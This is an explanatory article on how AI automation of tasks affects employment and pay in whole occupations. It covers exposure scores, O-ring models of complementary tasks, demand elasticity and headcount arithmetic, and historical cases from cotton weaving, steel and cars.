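# Bottleneck tasks and the automation of whole occupations

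## What does it mean that AI can do most of a job?

To study what happens to workers when AI takes over part of their work, many economists split an occupation into tasks, judge which tasks a machine can handle, and then try to estimate how many people employers will still want, and at what wage. Two people can agree exactly on what the machine can do and still differ by a factor of ten on how many workers will remain.

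At a briefing in New York on 5 May 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that if you automate 90 percent of a job, "then everyone does the 10% of the job", and that this last tenth grows to fill people's time and makes them about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, took this as a softer line from someone known for forecasts of job loss. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, grants that the last tenth can grow this way, but says that lawyers whose work is nine-tenths automated may instead have less legal work to do, and firms may need fewer of them.

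The arithmetic is the same in both readings. Suppose a firm employs ten people for 40 hours a week each, and software takes over 36 of every 40 hours. Four hours per person remain, or 40 hours in all, which is one full-time job. The firm keeps one worker if sales stay the same, three if sales triple, and all ten if sales grow tenfold. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs*, an essay by Imas, one of the economists whose arguments Amodei was recalling, describes the same case in a calculator factory. Ten workers who each make one calculator a day learn to make ten, the public wants no more calculators than before, and nine workers lose their jobs. Amodei told the briefing that "Companies have a choice" between doing the same with less and doing more with the same, but they can do more only up to the amount that customers will buy.

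The remark also describes a stage that may not last. Amodei had described the same pattern in farming in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay. As threshing machines and seed drills took over more of the work, farmers did ten times as much of the remaining tenth. Then tractors and combine harvesters took over nearly all the work, and farm employment fell steeply. He expects AI to close its remaining gaps much faster than farm machinery did, because developers can collect examples of whatever a model still does badly and train the next model on them.

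### Tasks, jobs and occupations

A *task* is a unit of work that an employer can give to a person or a machine, such as reading a scan or drafting a letter. A *job* is the set of tasks that an employer pays one worker to do, and an *occupation*, such as radiologist, is all the jobs with roughly the same tasks. Under *partial automation*, machines do some of a job's tasks and a person does the rest. Under *full automation*, machines do every task the output requires, so the employer needs no worker. A *bottleneck task* is one that the output requires but that a machine cannot yet do well enough or is not allowed to do. *Displacement* is people losing work because machines took over what they did.

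Under these definitions, both readings of Amodei's remark describe partial automation. A firm that keeps one worker in ten has not fully automated the work, because that worker still does four of every forty hours of it. An occupation can therefore lose most of its workers even though every remaining job still needs a person.

### The task-based view

Reasoning about jobs in terms of their tasks owes much to a 2003 paper on computers by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane. They sorted work as routine or non-routine, and as cognitive or manual. They argued that computers replace people in routine tasks, which a programmer can write down as rules, and make people more productive at solving problems and dealing with other people.

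Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later built this into a model of the whole economy. *Automation* (Restrepo 2023), a review of the field, describes the model. Making anything requires completing a list of tasks, and each task goes to whichever is cheaper, a worker or a machine. If a worker earns *w* dollars an hour and finishes *a* units of a task an hour, each unit costs *w/a* dollars, and the firm switches to a machine once it can do the task for less.

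Automating a task has two effects on demand for labour. In a made-up example, a product costs $100 to make, all of it wages, and $30 of that pays for one task. A machine that does the task for $6 lowers the cost to $76, and one that does it for $28 lowers the cost to $98. People lose the same $30 of work either way, which Restrepo calls the displacement effect. The saving, the *productivity effect*, is $24 with the first machine and $2 with the second. This saving can lower prices, raise sales and so increase demand for the $70 of work that people still do. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines like the second "so-so" technologies. A machine only slightly cheaper than the worker is about the worst case for labour, because it displaces just as much work but saves too little to raise demand for the remaining work by much.

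The model has a third channel, *new tasks*. Technology creates work that nobody did before, and some of it goes to people. In an example from Gans, when AI begins to read medical images, a hospital may want a specialist to monitor the AI. Amodei doubts that this channel will help workers much in the case of AI, because a system with a person's general abilities will be good at the new tasks too.

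Restrepo finds wide support for the displacement effect in studies of earlier automation, especially studies of industrial robots. Studies also commonly find that firms that automate tend to add workers compared with their rivals, but Restrepo rejects the conclusion that automation creates jobs overall. A firm that has cut its costs would grow relative to its competitors even if total employment were falling.

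### How an exposure score works

The model does not specify which tasks AI can take over. Economists try to estimate this with scores for *exposure*, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. The scores are usually based on O\*NET, a database that the US Department of Labor sponsors. According to Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, O\*NET groups some 55,000 job titles into about 900 occupations and breaks those down into about 18,000 task statements. Surveys then ask workers whether they do each task, and how often.

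*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) introduced a rule that much later work has copied. A task counts as exposed if a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, would at least halve the time a person needs for it with no loss of quality. Human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4 sorted tasks into three classes. E0 means no such saving, E1 means the chatbot alone achieves it, and E2 means it would take extra software built on the model. The paper gives tasks that O\*NET marks as core to an occupation twice the weight of supplemental ones.

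Take an invented job, a claims handler at an insurance company, with ten tasks:

| Task | Type | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise incoming claim forms | core | E1 |
| Write letters to claimants | core | E1 |
| Answer routine questions by email | core | E1 |
| Check the claim against the policy | core | E2 |
| Estimate repair costs from company records | core | E2 |
| Inspect the damaged property | core | E0 |
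| Negotiate the settlement in person | core | E0 |
| Compile the monthly report | supplemental | E1 |
| Enter decisions in the company's system | supplemental | E2 |
| Search old claims for signs of fraud | supplemental | E2 |

Seven core tasks at weight 2 and three supplemental tasks at weight 1 make 17. The E1 tasks add up to 7, the E2 tasks to 6 and the E0 tasks to 4. Eloundou and colleagues report three scores, which differ only in the credit they give to E2:

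- α counts E1 alone: 7/17, or 41 percent.
- β counts E1 in full and E2 at half: (7 + 3)/17, or 59 percent.
- ζ counts both in full: 13/17, or 76 percent.

AI "can do most of" this job on two of the three scores. But if inspections and negotiations take 40 percent of the handler's hours and the other eight tasks take 7.5 percent each, weighting by time lowers β from 59 to 45 percent. If AI, with all the extra software in place, exactly halves the time for all eight exposed tasks, the handler saves 30 percent of the week. That is the minimum, because a task counts as exposed only if AI saves at least half the time, and Eloundou and colleagues found in their own checks that the model could do the core of the work or nearly all of it for most tasks that met this threshold. Still, a handler whose job scores 76 percent could be busy for 70 percent of the old hours.

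Real jobs are similarly lopsided. Bouquet and Sheffi estimate that the median occupation has 19 tasks and that, on average, the three largest take about 31 percent of the labour. They infer these shares from how often workers do each task, assuming that every occurrence takes equally long, so they give too little weight to rare tasks that take days.

The best-known results in this literature use β. Eloundou and colleagues put about 80 percent of US workers in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19 percent in occupations with at least half exposed. They said that the measure does not distinguish AI that helps a worker from AI that replaces one. Such numbers also depend heavily on the half credit for E2. In *Who Counts as Exposed*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) recounted the 2023 labels with the credit set anywhere from zero to one. The number of US workers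 in occupations scoring above 0.5 ranged from 5.5 million to 74.1 million, with 36.2 million at the usual half. They argue that no data can settle the choice of how much a speed-up should count when nobody has yet built the software for it.

Exposure scores also depend on which model does the rating. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication by Yin and colleagues, who gave the 2023 rubric to ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 and got average scores that differed 3.6-fold. The models disagreed most about supervisors and about occupations that mix desk work with physical work. A different rubric can give more consistent scores. *What Jobs Can AI Learn* (2026) builds its measure around reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and three newer models gave average occupation scores of 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1. Those scores correlate at above 0.9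 with the 2023 β, but leaving out tasks that the models ruled out as physical lowers the correlation to about 0.4. Much of the agreement between exposure scores is therefore agreement that chatbots don't do physical work, and the scores agree much less on office work, where the worry about AI is greatest.

Scores for individual occupations can also change a lot. Mouchel and colleagues had seven newer models rate every task using current evidence, then calibrated the results to actual use of Anthropic's Claude. The score for general pediatricians fell from 0.48 to 0.05, and the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86.

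### Rating the occupation or rating its tasks

Ten years before *GPTs are GPTs*, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne had asked a blunter question: could computers do this occupation? In their 2013 study they labelled a subset of US occupations by hand, trained a classifier on those labels, and used it to give each of 702 occupations a probability of automation. They called anything above 70 percent high risk, and 47 percent of US employment fell into that group. (Retellings sometimes turn this into 47 percent of occupations, which is a different quantity.)

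Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn instead estimated the risk from the tasks people do. Some bookkeepers key in invoices all day and others spend half the week with clients, and the second job is much harder to automate. Accounting for such differences lowers the high-risk share to between 9 and 14 percent across OECD countries, according to the summary in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026). The occupation-level figure is three to five times as large. Most of the people whom Frey and Osborne had placed at high risk did at least some things that a computer of the time could not. These figures don't count jobs lost, and they all predate large language models, so the gap between them is more useful today than either figure.

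Rating task by task avoids treating everyone with the same job title alike, but it brings in an assumption of its own. The claims handler's score was calculated by labeling each task, multiplying the label by the task's weight, and adding up the results. Imas points out that this sum treats tasks as *separable*, meaning that automating one has no effect on how well the worker does another, and the effect on the job is the total of the effects on its parts. Eloundou and colleagues had raised this problem themselves. They noted that some tasks have to come before others, and that if a list of tasks is a poor picture of how people work, their analysis "would largely be invalidated".

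For the claims handler, the inspection has a weight of 2 out of 17. Taken literally, the sum implies that an insurer that stopped inspecting property would still get 88 percent of the handler's output. In practice the insurer could not safely pay the claims, however well written its letters were, because when the qualities of tasks multiply, one missing task can spoil the rest. The sum also leaves out a gain, since a handler who spends less time on letters can inspect more houses, or inspect each one more carefully, and the labels on the other eight tasks don't measure what that is worth.

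## Why can one remaining task keep a worker in the job?

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) uses the idea that the qualities of tasks multiply to explain how small differences in skill between countries can produce very large differences in income. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded in 1986 because cold weather made its O-rings, which are rubber seals, malfunction. Kremer argued that many ordinary products are fragile in the same way. A company with excellent design, manufacturing and accounting can fail because of bad marketing, and a garment with a slight flaw sells at half price.

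In Kremer's model a product takes *n* tasks, each with its own worker. A worker's skill, *q*, is the share of the product's maximum value that survives that worker's part in making it. A *q* of 0.95 can describe someone who gets the task right 95 times in 100 and ruins the product the other five times, or someone who always knocks 5 percent off its value. Leaving capital aside, expected output is

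*V* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

where *V* is the value of a perfect product. Ten workers with a skill of 0.95 produce 60 percent of that value, and ten with a skill of 0.99 produce 90 percent. A 4 percent difference in skill becomes a 51 percent difference in output and, because wages in the model follow output, in pay. Kremer also assumes that firms cannot replace quality with quantity within a single production line. Two mediocre chefs don't add up to one good one.

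Multiplication also makes good workers more valuable to each other. A firm with nine excellent workers gains more from an excellent tenth than a firm with nine poor ones, so it will pay more for that person. Kremer offers this as a reason secretaries at investment banks earn more than those at retail banks.

Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, applied the same reasoning to machines. Suppose a perfect product sells for $1,000, and training would raise the tenth worker's *q* from 0.5 to 1. If the other nine tasks each have a quality of 0.5, the training adds about $1 to the product's value. If machines raise those nine tasks to 0.99, the same training adds $457. Autor concluded that when machines make some steps of a process more reliable, the steps that people still do almost always become more valuable.

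However, a remaining task can preserve the job without keeping the same worker in it, so the gain may go to someone else. As cash machines took over routine cash handling, banks began to value tellers who could sell loans and credit cards. Autor thought a teller who could only count money would do badly at a modern bank.

### One worker with ten tasks

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a job in which one worker does all the tasks in a fixed number of hours. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and, if quality depends on time, does them better, which the paper calls the *focus effect*.

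Imas sets out the algebra. The worker has *h* hours and spends *h*ₛ of them on task *s*, which gives that task a quality of *a* × *h*ₛ, where *a* is the worker's productivity. The worker does best to divide the hours evenly, because a product of numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal (4 × 4 is 16, but 5 × 3 is only 15). With *n* tasks, each has quality *ah*/*n*, and output is

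(*ah*/*n*)ⁿ

The firm can rent a machine for any task at a cost of *r*. The machine does the task at a fixed quality, θ, and takes none of the worker's time. If the firm automates *k* tasks, the worker divides the same hours among the remaining *n* − *k*, and output becomes

θᵏ × (*ah*/(*n*−*k*))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If the machine is exactly as good as the worker originally was, then θ equals *ah*/*n*, and automation multiplies output by (*n*/(*n*−*k*))ⁿ⁻ᵏ, the ratio of the second expression to the first.

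In a job with ten tasks and a 40-hour week split evenly among them, each task gets four hours. When a machine takes over one task, the other nine get 4.4 hours each and improve by 11 percent, which together makes output 2.6 times as large. When machines take over five, the other five get eight hours each and become twice as good, which makes output 32 times as large. When machines take over nine, the last task gets all 40 hours and becomes ten times as good, which makes output ten times as large. The gain peaks in between because automating each further task raises the quality of the remaining tasks but leaves fewer of them to multiply together.

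Output can rise even if the machines are worse than the worker was. Output is unchanged when machine quality θ, as a fraction of the worker's original quality, equals ((*n*−*k*)/*n*) raised to the power (*n*−*k*)/*k*. In the table, 100 percent is the worker's quality before any automation.

| Tasks automated | Hours for each remaining task | Output if machines match the worker's original quality | Machine quality at which output breaks even | Quality a machine needs to take one more task without lowering output |
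|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | – | 39% |
| 1 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 39% | 43% |
| 5 | 8 | 32 | 50% | 82% |
| 6 | 10 | 39 | 54% | 105% |
| 8 | 20 | 25 | 67% | 250% |
| 9 | 40 | 10 | 77% | 1,000% |
| 10 | – | 1 | 100% | – |

The right-hand column shows why the last task is the hardest to take over. A machine with 39 percent of the worker's original quality can take the first task without reducing output, because the worker makes up the difference by spending more time on the other nine. When one task remains, the worker spends the whole week on it instead of four hours and does it ten times as well as before. A machine that matched only the worker's original quality would cut output by nine-tenths, so it needs ten times that quality to take over the task without loss.

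A firm may accept lower output to save a wage if doing so raises its profit. Suppose the original output sells for $1,000 a week, the worker earns $900, each machine rents for $10 a week, and customers will pay ten times as much for ten times the output. Without automation the firm makes $100 a week. With nine machines and the worker it makes $10,000 − $900 − $90, or $9,010. With ten machines and no worker it makes $1,000 − $100, or $900. Replacing the worker saves $890 in costs but loses $9,000 in sales. It would raise profit only if the tenth machine were more than about 9.1 times as good as the worker originally was.

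### What this changes for firms and for pay

In Gans and Goldfarb's model, automating one task changes the return to automating the others. Unlike in the task-based view, ten identical machines for ten identical tasks can differ greatly in value depending on when the firm adopts each one. If the original output is worth $1,000 a week, the first machine adds about $1,600, the fifth adds about $10,600, and the seventh reduces output by about $2,000.

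Another result is that firms automate tasks in groups. Suppose machines rent for $3,000 a week per task, with everything else as before. One machine would bring in $1,600, less than its rent, while six would bring in about $38,000 and cost $18,000. A firm that tried out tools one at a time would reject the first and never discover that six together would be profitable. If machine quality improves gradually at that rent, the firm automates nothing until the machines reach 87 percent of the worker's original quality, then automates five tasks at once.

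*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) derives lumpy adoption from a different mechanism. In its model, AI can carry out several consecutive steps while a person checks only the result of the last one. Suppose a worker needs 30 minutes to check a report, and the AI writes a good one nine times in ten. If the AI tries again after each failure, checking takes 33 minutes on average. The worker also spends 10 minutes doing the analysis behind the report by hand, for a total of 43 minutes. If the AI does the analysis too, and gets it right eight times in ten, the worker spends an average of 42 minutes, all of it checking reports. The firm therefore saves time by handing over the analysis, even if the worker would be the better choice for that step on its own because checking it separately would take more than 10 minutes.

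The two models therefore differ on how safe a remaining task is. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, each task that machines take over makes the worker better at the remaining ones. In the chain model, stopping for a human step takes time, and a person's advantage at a step matters less when AI already does the steps on either side.

Demirer and colleagues found signs of chaining in current use. They combined the exposure ratings from *GPTs are GPTs* with records of what people use Anthropic's Claude for. Because O\*NET does not list tasks in the order people do them, they took the order from documented business processes and, for whole occupations, from a language model. Steps done by AI were next to each other far more often than expected by chance. Similar steps were more likely to be done by AI in workflows where AI also did the neighbouring steps. When the same share of steps was exposed,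 AI did a smaller share of the work if those steps were scattered. These findings support the claim that adoption is lumpy, but the study doesn't test whether workers do the remaining tasks better.

In Trammell's *Workflows and Automation*, a worker may keep doing tasks a machine could do because doing them makes the worker better at related tasks. An accountant, for example, might keep some of the bookkeeping to learn where a client's money goes. In this model, automating the first few tasks in a related group raises output little or not at all. Automating the rest raises it more, because the firm can then adopt the machines fully. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, the worker gains from the first machine immediately, because dropping a task doesn't reduce the worker's skill at the others.

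Pay can also rise under partial automation. In the example, a firm with no machines could pay the worker at most the $1,000 its output brings in. With nine machines, it could pay up to $9,010 and still do no worse than it would with ten machines and no worker. Autor (2026) makes the same point for a whole economy in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*. As long as a fixed share of the work needs people, the output an extra worker adds grows as fast as total output.

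Within that range, the worker's pay depends partly on how many other people can do the last task. Autor's 2015 article mentions an extreme case, US real estate brokers, whose average earnings did not rise with house prices because so many new brokers entered the occupation. Pay also depends on how good the next machine is. If a machine appears that does the last task at five times the worker's original quality, the firm still prefers to employ the worker at $900 a week. But it could now make $4,900 without anyone, so the most it would pay falls from $9,010 to $5,010. The worker still has the task but has lost nearly half of the room to bargain. Gans cautions more generally that once full automation becomes credible, the effect on wages is harder to predict, because the worker is more valuable and the firm has a better alternative.

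### Does quality keep rising with time?

The tenfold gain depends on ten times the hours producing ten times the quality. A lawyer who spends 40 hours on a strategy instead of four will probably produce a better one, but probably not one ten times better.

Suppose instead that quality rises with the square root of time, so that quadrupling the hours doubles it. With nine tasks automated, output rises by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The machines need 88 percent of the worker's original quality to break even, up from 77. To take over the last task without lowering output, a machine has to be only 3.2 times as good as the worker originally was. At the prices above, the firm still earns more by keeping the worker, and would do so as long as doubling the time spent on the last task improved its quality by at least 21 percent.

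The result changes if quality has a ceiling, as it does in Kremer's model, where *q* is a share of maximum value and cannot exceed 1. A worker who already does each task at 0.95 can improve the last one by only about 5 percent, however much time is available. At the original pace, that takes 4.2 hours, leaving the other 35.8 hours of the week idle. Under Kremer's definition, a tenfold improvement is possible only if the worker was doing the task at a tenth of the best possible quality or worse. The large gains that Gans and Goldfarb describe therefore depend on a kind of quality that Kremer's model doesn't include.

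The next table compares the three cases when nine tasks are automated, at the same prices and with machines as good as the worker originally was.

| How quality responds to time | Output with the worker on the last task | Weekly profit with the worker | Weekly profit with ten machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 10 | $9,010 | $900 |
| With the square root | 3.2 | $2,172 | $900 |
| Ceiling, starting from 0.95 | 1.05 | $63 | $900 |

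With a ceiling, the firm drops the worker as soon as a machine can do the last task as well as the worker originally did. If no machine can do it, or the law requires a person, the product is worthless without one, because multiplying by zero gives zero. The firm then has to employ someone, but for 4.2 hours per production line instead of 40, so one person could cover nine lines. Multiplication alone explains why some human work remains, but every worker stays busy all week only if the extra time improves the work or the firm sells much more of it.

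The comparison also depends on the firm having only one production line. Kremer lets firms copy the whole process as often as they like. If this firm can do so, ten lines without a worker produce as much as one line with a worker at ten times the quality. With machines at $10 a week, the ten lines earn $9,000 and the single line earns $9,010. At $5, the ten lines earn more, $9,500 against $9,055. The worker is safe from cheap machines only where customers won't accept ten ordinary results in place of one excellent one. Someone choosing a defence lawyer for a murder trial wouldn't accept that trade, but a shopping site buying product descriptions might.

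### Where the freed time goes

Even where more time would improve the last task, the worker may not have that time. In the model an automated task takes none of the worker's hours, but in practice people often check what the machine has done. If checking takes two hours a week for each of nine automated tasks, the worker has 22 hours left for the last one, and output rises 5.5-fold if it is proportional to the time spent on that task. If checking takes four hours, as long as doing the task by hand, output does not rise.

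Attention also doesn't always move to where it would help most. *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) reviews research showing that automation often makes easy work easier without relieving people during hard work. Autopilot lowers pilots' mental workload on a straight flight, when it is already low. In one study, software that helped air traffic controllers detect and resolve conflicts between aircraft didn't reduce their workload in other demanding parts of the job, such as communicating and handing aircraft over. This research covers people at the controls over minutes or hours. An employer who reorganises a job over months has more ways to reallocate workers' time, so it is better evidence that the focus effect isn't automatic than that the effect doesn't exist.

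Gans (2026), in *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, models O-ring jobs in which workers give unpaid extra time to the tasks they enjoy. An employer who pays by the hour can set a minimum for each task but can't stop a worker from spending extra time on a favourite. Gans finds that this gives firms an additional reason to automate an enjoyable task, which is to limit the time workers spend on it. In the ten-task job, if eight tasks are automated and the worker spends 20 hours on each of the other two, output is 25 times the original. If the worker instead spends 30 hours on one and 10 on the other, output is only about 19 times the original.

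### Which jobs fit, and what this does to exposure scores

Gans and Imas mostly use examples of jobs where quality is open-ended. Gans describes a manager who spends less time on scheduling and more on a difficult negotiation, and a lawyer who moves from document review to strategy. Imas describes a management consultant who leaves the first pass at data analysis and slides to AI and spends more time with the client. The tasks these workers spend more time on have no obvious point at which they can't be done better, but each probably has diminishing returns, which would put these jobs closer to the square-root case than to the proportional one.

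Payroll and invoice processing are closer to the ceiling. A payslip is either right or wrong, and spending ten times as long on a correct one doesn't improve it. Gans expects more direct displacement in clerical work, but says much depends on whether AI removes the expert tasks or the simple ones. In other jobs, the quality of one task hardly affects the value of the rest. An office assistant can book travel badly without spoiling the supply orders, so an exposure score, which adds up the tasks, describes that job fairly well.

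A single job can also contain both kinds of task. AI leaves the insurance claims handler two tasks, inspection and negotiation. The inspection is finished once the handler has recorded all the damage. The negotiation might keep improving with more preparation, so the handler's freed hours are worth more there.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores overstate displacement when tasks are complements, meaning that doing one well raises the value of doing the others well. A job with nine exposed tasks out of ten scores 90 percent, yet in their model the firm may keep the worker for the full week at higher pay. This applies more to the consultant than to the payroll clerk, whose 90 percent score could be roughly accurate. Scores can also be too low. Imas points to truck drivers, whose moderate score understates the risk because so much of the job is one task, driving.

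To correct the scores, economists would need to know how quickly, in each occupation, the quality of work rises with the time spent on it. Gans has called on researchers to record how long workers spend on each task before and after their employers adopt AI, and how well they do the tasks that remain.

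## How many workers do the remaining tasks need, and at what pay?

When software takes over most of a job, the worker can use the freed hours to do the remaining tasks better, which is the focus effect in Gans and Goldfarb's model, or to do them as well as before for more customers. A payroll clerk who no longer keys in timesheets, for example, could produce payslips for ten times as many people. Employers want one payslip per employee however little it costs, so they would need fewer clerks. Demand for many other products rises when they get cheaper, and the size of that rise determines how many workers the remaining tasks need.

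### The headcount formula

The *elasticity of demand*, written ε, is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one percent. Suppose a product takes ten hours of labour at $20 an hour and has no other costs, so competing firms sell it for $200. Software then takes over nine of the ten hours for free, so each unit takes one hour of labour and competition pushes the price down to $20.

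More generally, if machines take over a share *s* of the labour time, the hours per unit and the price both fall to (1 − *s*) of what they were. If ε stays the same as the price falls, sales grow by a factor of (1 − *s*)^(−ε). The number of workers is the hours per unit times the units sold, so it changes by a factor of

(1 − *s*) × (1 − *s*)^(−ε) = (1 − *s*)^(1 − ε)

With *s* at 0.9, this factor is 0.32 if ε is 0.5, 1 if ε is 1, and 3.16 if ε is 1.5, so an occupation of 100 people would shrink to 32, stay at 100, or grow to 316. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) gives the same result for small improvements: when output per hour rises by 1 percent, employment changes by (ε − 1) percent.

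The dividing line is at 1 because wages are the only cost in this example, so all customer spending on the product goes to wages. If total spending stays the same after the price falls, firms can pay the same number of people. If it rises, employment grows.

The elasticity is about 0.5 for the ten-person firm that keeps three workers when its sales triple, and zero for the calculator factory that lays off nine workers in ten. It has to be at least 1 for everyone to keep working and turn out ten times as much, as in Amodei's remark.

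*s* is a share of hours, so an exposure score can't replace it. The insurance claims handler whose job scores 76 percent saves 30 percent of the week if AI halves the time for every exposed task. With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula gives 84 such handlers for every 100 employed before. Using the exposure score as *s* would give 49.

### When the machines cost money

The formula assumes that machines are free, that labour is the firm's only cost, that customers get the whole saving, and that wages stay the same. To relax the first assumption, suppose machines cost a tenth as much as the labour they replace. Automating a share *s* of the work then multiplies the price by (1 − 0.9*s*) and the number of workers by (1 − *s*) × (1 − 0.9*s*)^(−ε). The table shows how many of 100 workers remain.

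| Share of labour time automated | Free machines, ε = 0.5 | Free machines, ε = 1 | Free machines, ε = 1.5 | Machines at a tenth of the labour cost, ε = 0.5 | Same, ε = 1 | Same, ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71 | 100 | 141 | 67 | 91 | 123 |
| 75% | 50 | 100 | 200 | 44 | 77 | 135 |
| 90% | 32 | 100 | 316 | 23 | 53 | 121 |
| 99% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 3 | 9 | 28 |
| 100% | – | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

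At 90 percent automation, the price elasticity of demand needed to keep all 100 workers rises from 1 to about 1.4. It would have to exceed 24 with a "so-so" machine, as in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, that saved, for example, only a tenth of the labour cost.

The simple formula fails at full automation. If free machines did all the work, the price would be zero, and a constant elasticity would imply unlimited sales. If the machines cost something, total hours of labour are zero whatever the elasticity. For example, if the price falls to a tenth and the elasticity is 1.5, sales rise 32-fold, but each unit takes no labour.

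The last column also shows that workers might get little warning of job losses, even if they have seen employment grow for most of the process. With an elasticity of 1.5, employment grows until machines do about 78 percent of the work, and is still above its starting level when they do 93 percent. Nearly all the losses come in the last few percentage points. By then most of the price is the cost of the machines, so removing more labour hardly lowers the price or raises sales.

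Dropping the assumption that labour is the firm's only cost makes a bigger difference for many office jobs. Suppose claims handlers' pay makes up 5 percent of an insurance premium. If AI does 90 percent of their work for free, the premium falls by 4.5 percent. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, the insurer sells only about 7 percent more policies, so it needs about 11 handlers instead of 100. When an occupation accounts for a small part of the price, headcount falls almost as much as the hours needed per unit of output, even if customers respond strongly to lower prices.

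The relevant elasticity of demand is also that of the whole market. A firm that automates before its rivals can undercut them and take their customers, so its sales respond far more to a price cut than the industry's do.

### Weaving, steel and cars

Cotton weaving is the standard example of automation that created jobs. According to Bessen's *Toil and Technology* (2015), power looms automated 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the number of factory weaving jobs increased. Each weaver could produce 50 times as much per hour, so sales had to grow more than fiftyfold for employment to rise. For the US cotton industry as a whole, Bessen estimates that output per hour rose nearly thirtyfold over the century and consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, which would have required more than three times as much labour as before. Taken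 at face value, these figures imply a price elasticity of demand of about 1.35, but Americans were also getting richer, so the lower price can't account for the whole increase.

The same industry later lost nearly all its workers. American mills making broadwoven fabric employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Over the same period, the steel industry went from over 500,000 to 100,000. Bessen attributes some of these losses to trade, especially since the mid-1990s, but most of the decline since the 1950s to technology and changing demand. Output per hour had grown quickly all along, so faster automation can't explain why jobs grew in one century and fell in the next.

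Comparing industries leads to the same conclusion. Over the second half of the nineteenth century, output per hour in American corn, oats and wheat farming rose by 2.3 to 2.6 percent a year, more slowly than the 3 percent in cotton and steel mills. Yet agriculture's share of employment fell while the mills were hiring.

Bessen's explanation is that demand for these products became less elastic as they got cheaper. He starts from the French engineer Jules Dupuit's 1844 idea that people have many uses for a product and value some more than others. For example, people value a first set of clothes highly, but they buy curtains only when cloth is cheap.

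A made-up example shows what this does to employment. Suppose people have 1,000 possible uses for a yard of cloth, with values spread evenly from nothing to $10, and they buy cloth for every use worth more than the price. Weavers earn $10 a day, and their pay is the only cost.

| Price of a yard | Days of weaving per yard | Yards sold | Days of weaving in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | 0.8 | 200 | 160 |
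| $5 | 0.5 | 500 | 250 |
| $2 | 0.2 | 800 | 160 |
| $1 | 0.1 | 900 | 90 |

When cloth costs $8, it is too expensive for most uses, so a lower price adds many new ones. At $2, people already have cloth for most of what they want it for, so a lower price adds little. Employment rises and then falls, even though the technology keeps improving. Bessen shows that demand follows this pattern for several common distributions of value, if the price starts high enough.

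He then fitted such a curve to about two centuries of data on cotton, steel and cars, and estimated the elasticity at the start and end of each series. The last two columns show the headcount formula's results for his estimates when an improvement cuts the hours per unit by 10 percent.

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity | Effect on jobs, early | Effect on jobs, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
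| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) | +13% | −10% |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) | +30% | −8% |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) | +84% | −9% |

Bessen calls these elasticity estimates very rough. The model tracks demand closely, but he assumed a curve on which the elasticity always falls as the price falls, so his estimates were bound to decline. The data determined only how far they declined and when they fell below 1. The job counts are better evidence than the elasticities, and they show a long rise followed by a long fall in all three industries. Employment dropped below the model's predictions in steel after 1982 and in textiles after 1995, when imports took part of the market.

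For AI, then, the important question is how much unmet demand there is for what an occupation produces. Bessen expects jobs to grow where a technology meets large needs that people couldn't previously afford to satisfy, and to decline where customers already have about as much as they want. He limited this prediction to the next ten or twenty years because demand for a service such as health care or financial advice could also become saturated if AI quickly made it much cheaper. In addition, if AI completely replaced the people in an occupation, the elasticity of demand would no longer matter to them. Demand for cotton took more than a century to become saturated, which gave weavers' children and grandchildren time to choose other work.

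### Why pay can move the other way

The headcount formula holds wages constant, but factory weavers' pay rose sharply relative to other workers' in the late nineteenth century. By then the looms did most of the weaving, and the skills left to the weaver, such as keeping several looms running at once, had become more valuable. Bessen (2008), in *More Machines or Better Machines*, found that much of the saving in labour came from what weavers had learned, in addition to the savings from the inventions themselves.

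Britain's earlier experience was much worse. The MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026), which summarises research by Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, reports that when power looms arrived there in the early nineteenth century, the cotton industry's output and profits boomed while weavers' wages collapsed and stayed low for decades. The machine took over the work handloom weavers were skilled in, and the growing number of weaving jobs did them little good because the new jobs involved different work and went to other people.

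In *Expertise* (2025), David Autor and Neil Thompson of MIT build a theory of pay on this difference. They rank tasks by how much training each requires. A worker can do every task up to a certain level and none above it, and must do all the tasks in their occupation that machines don't. Suppose an occupation has five tasks, ranked from 1 (easiest) to 5. If a machine takes over tasks 4 and 5, anyone who can do task 3 now qualifies, so more people apply, pay falls and employment rises. If a machine takes over tasks 1 and 2, workers spend the whole day on harder work, which is worth more per hour, so pay rises. People who were useful mainly for the easy tasks are no longer needed, so employment falls.

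Both effects change the supply of qualified workers, whereas the headcount formula describes demand for them. Autor and Thompson use this to explain why pay and employment in an occupation can move in opposite directions.

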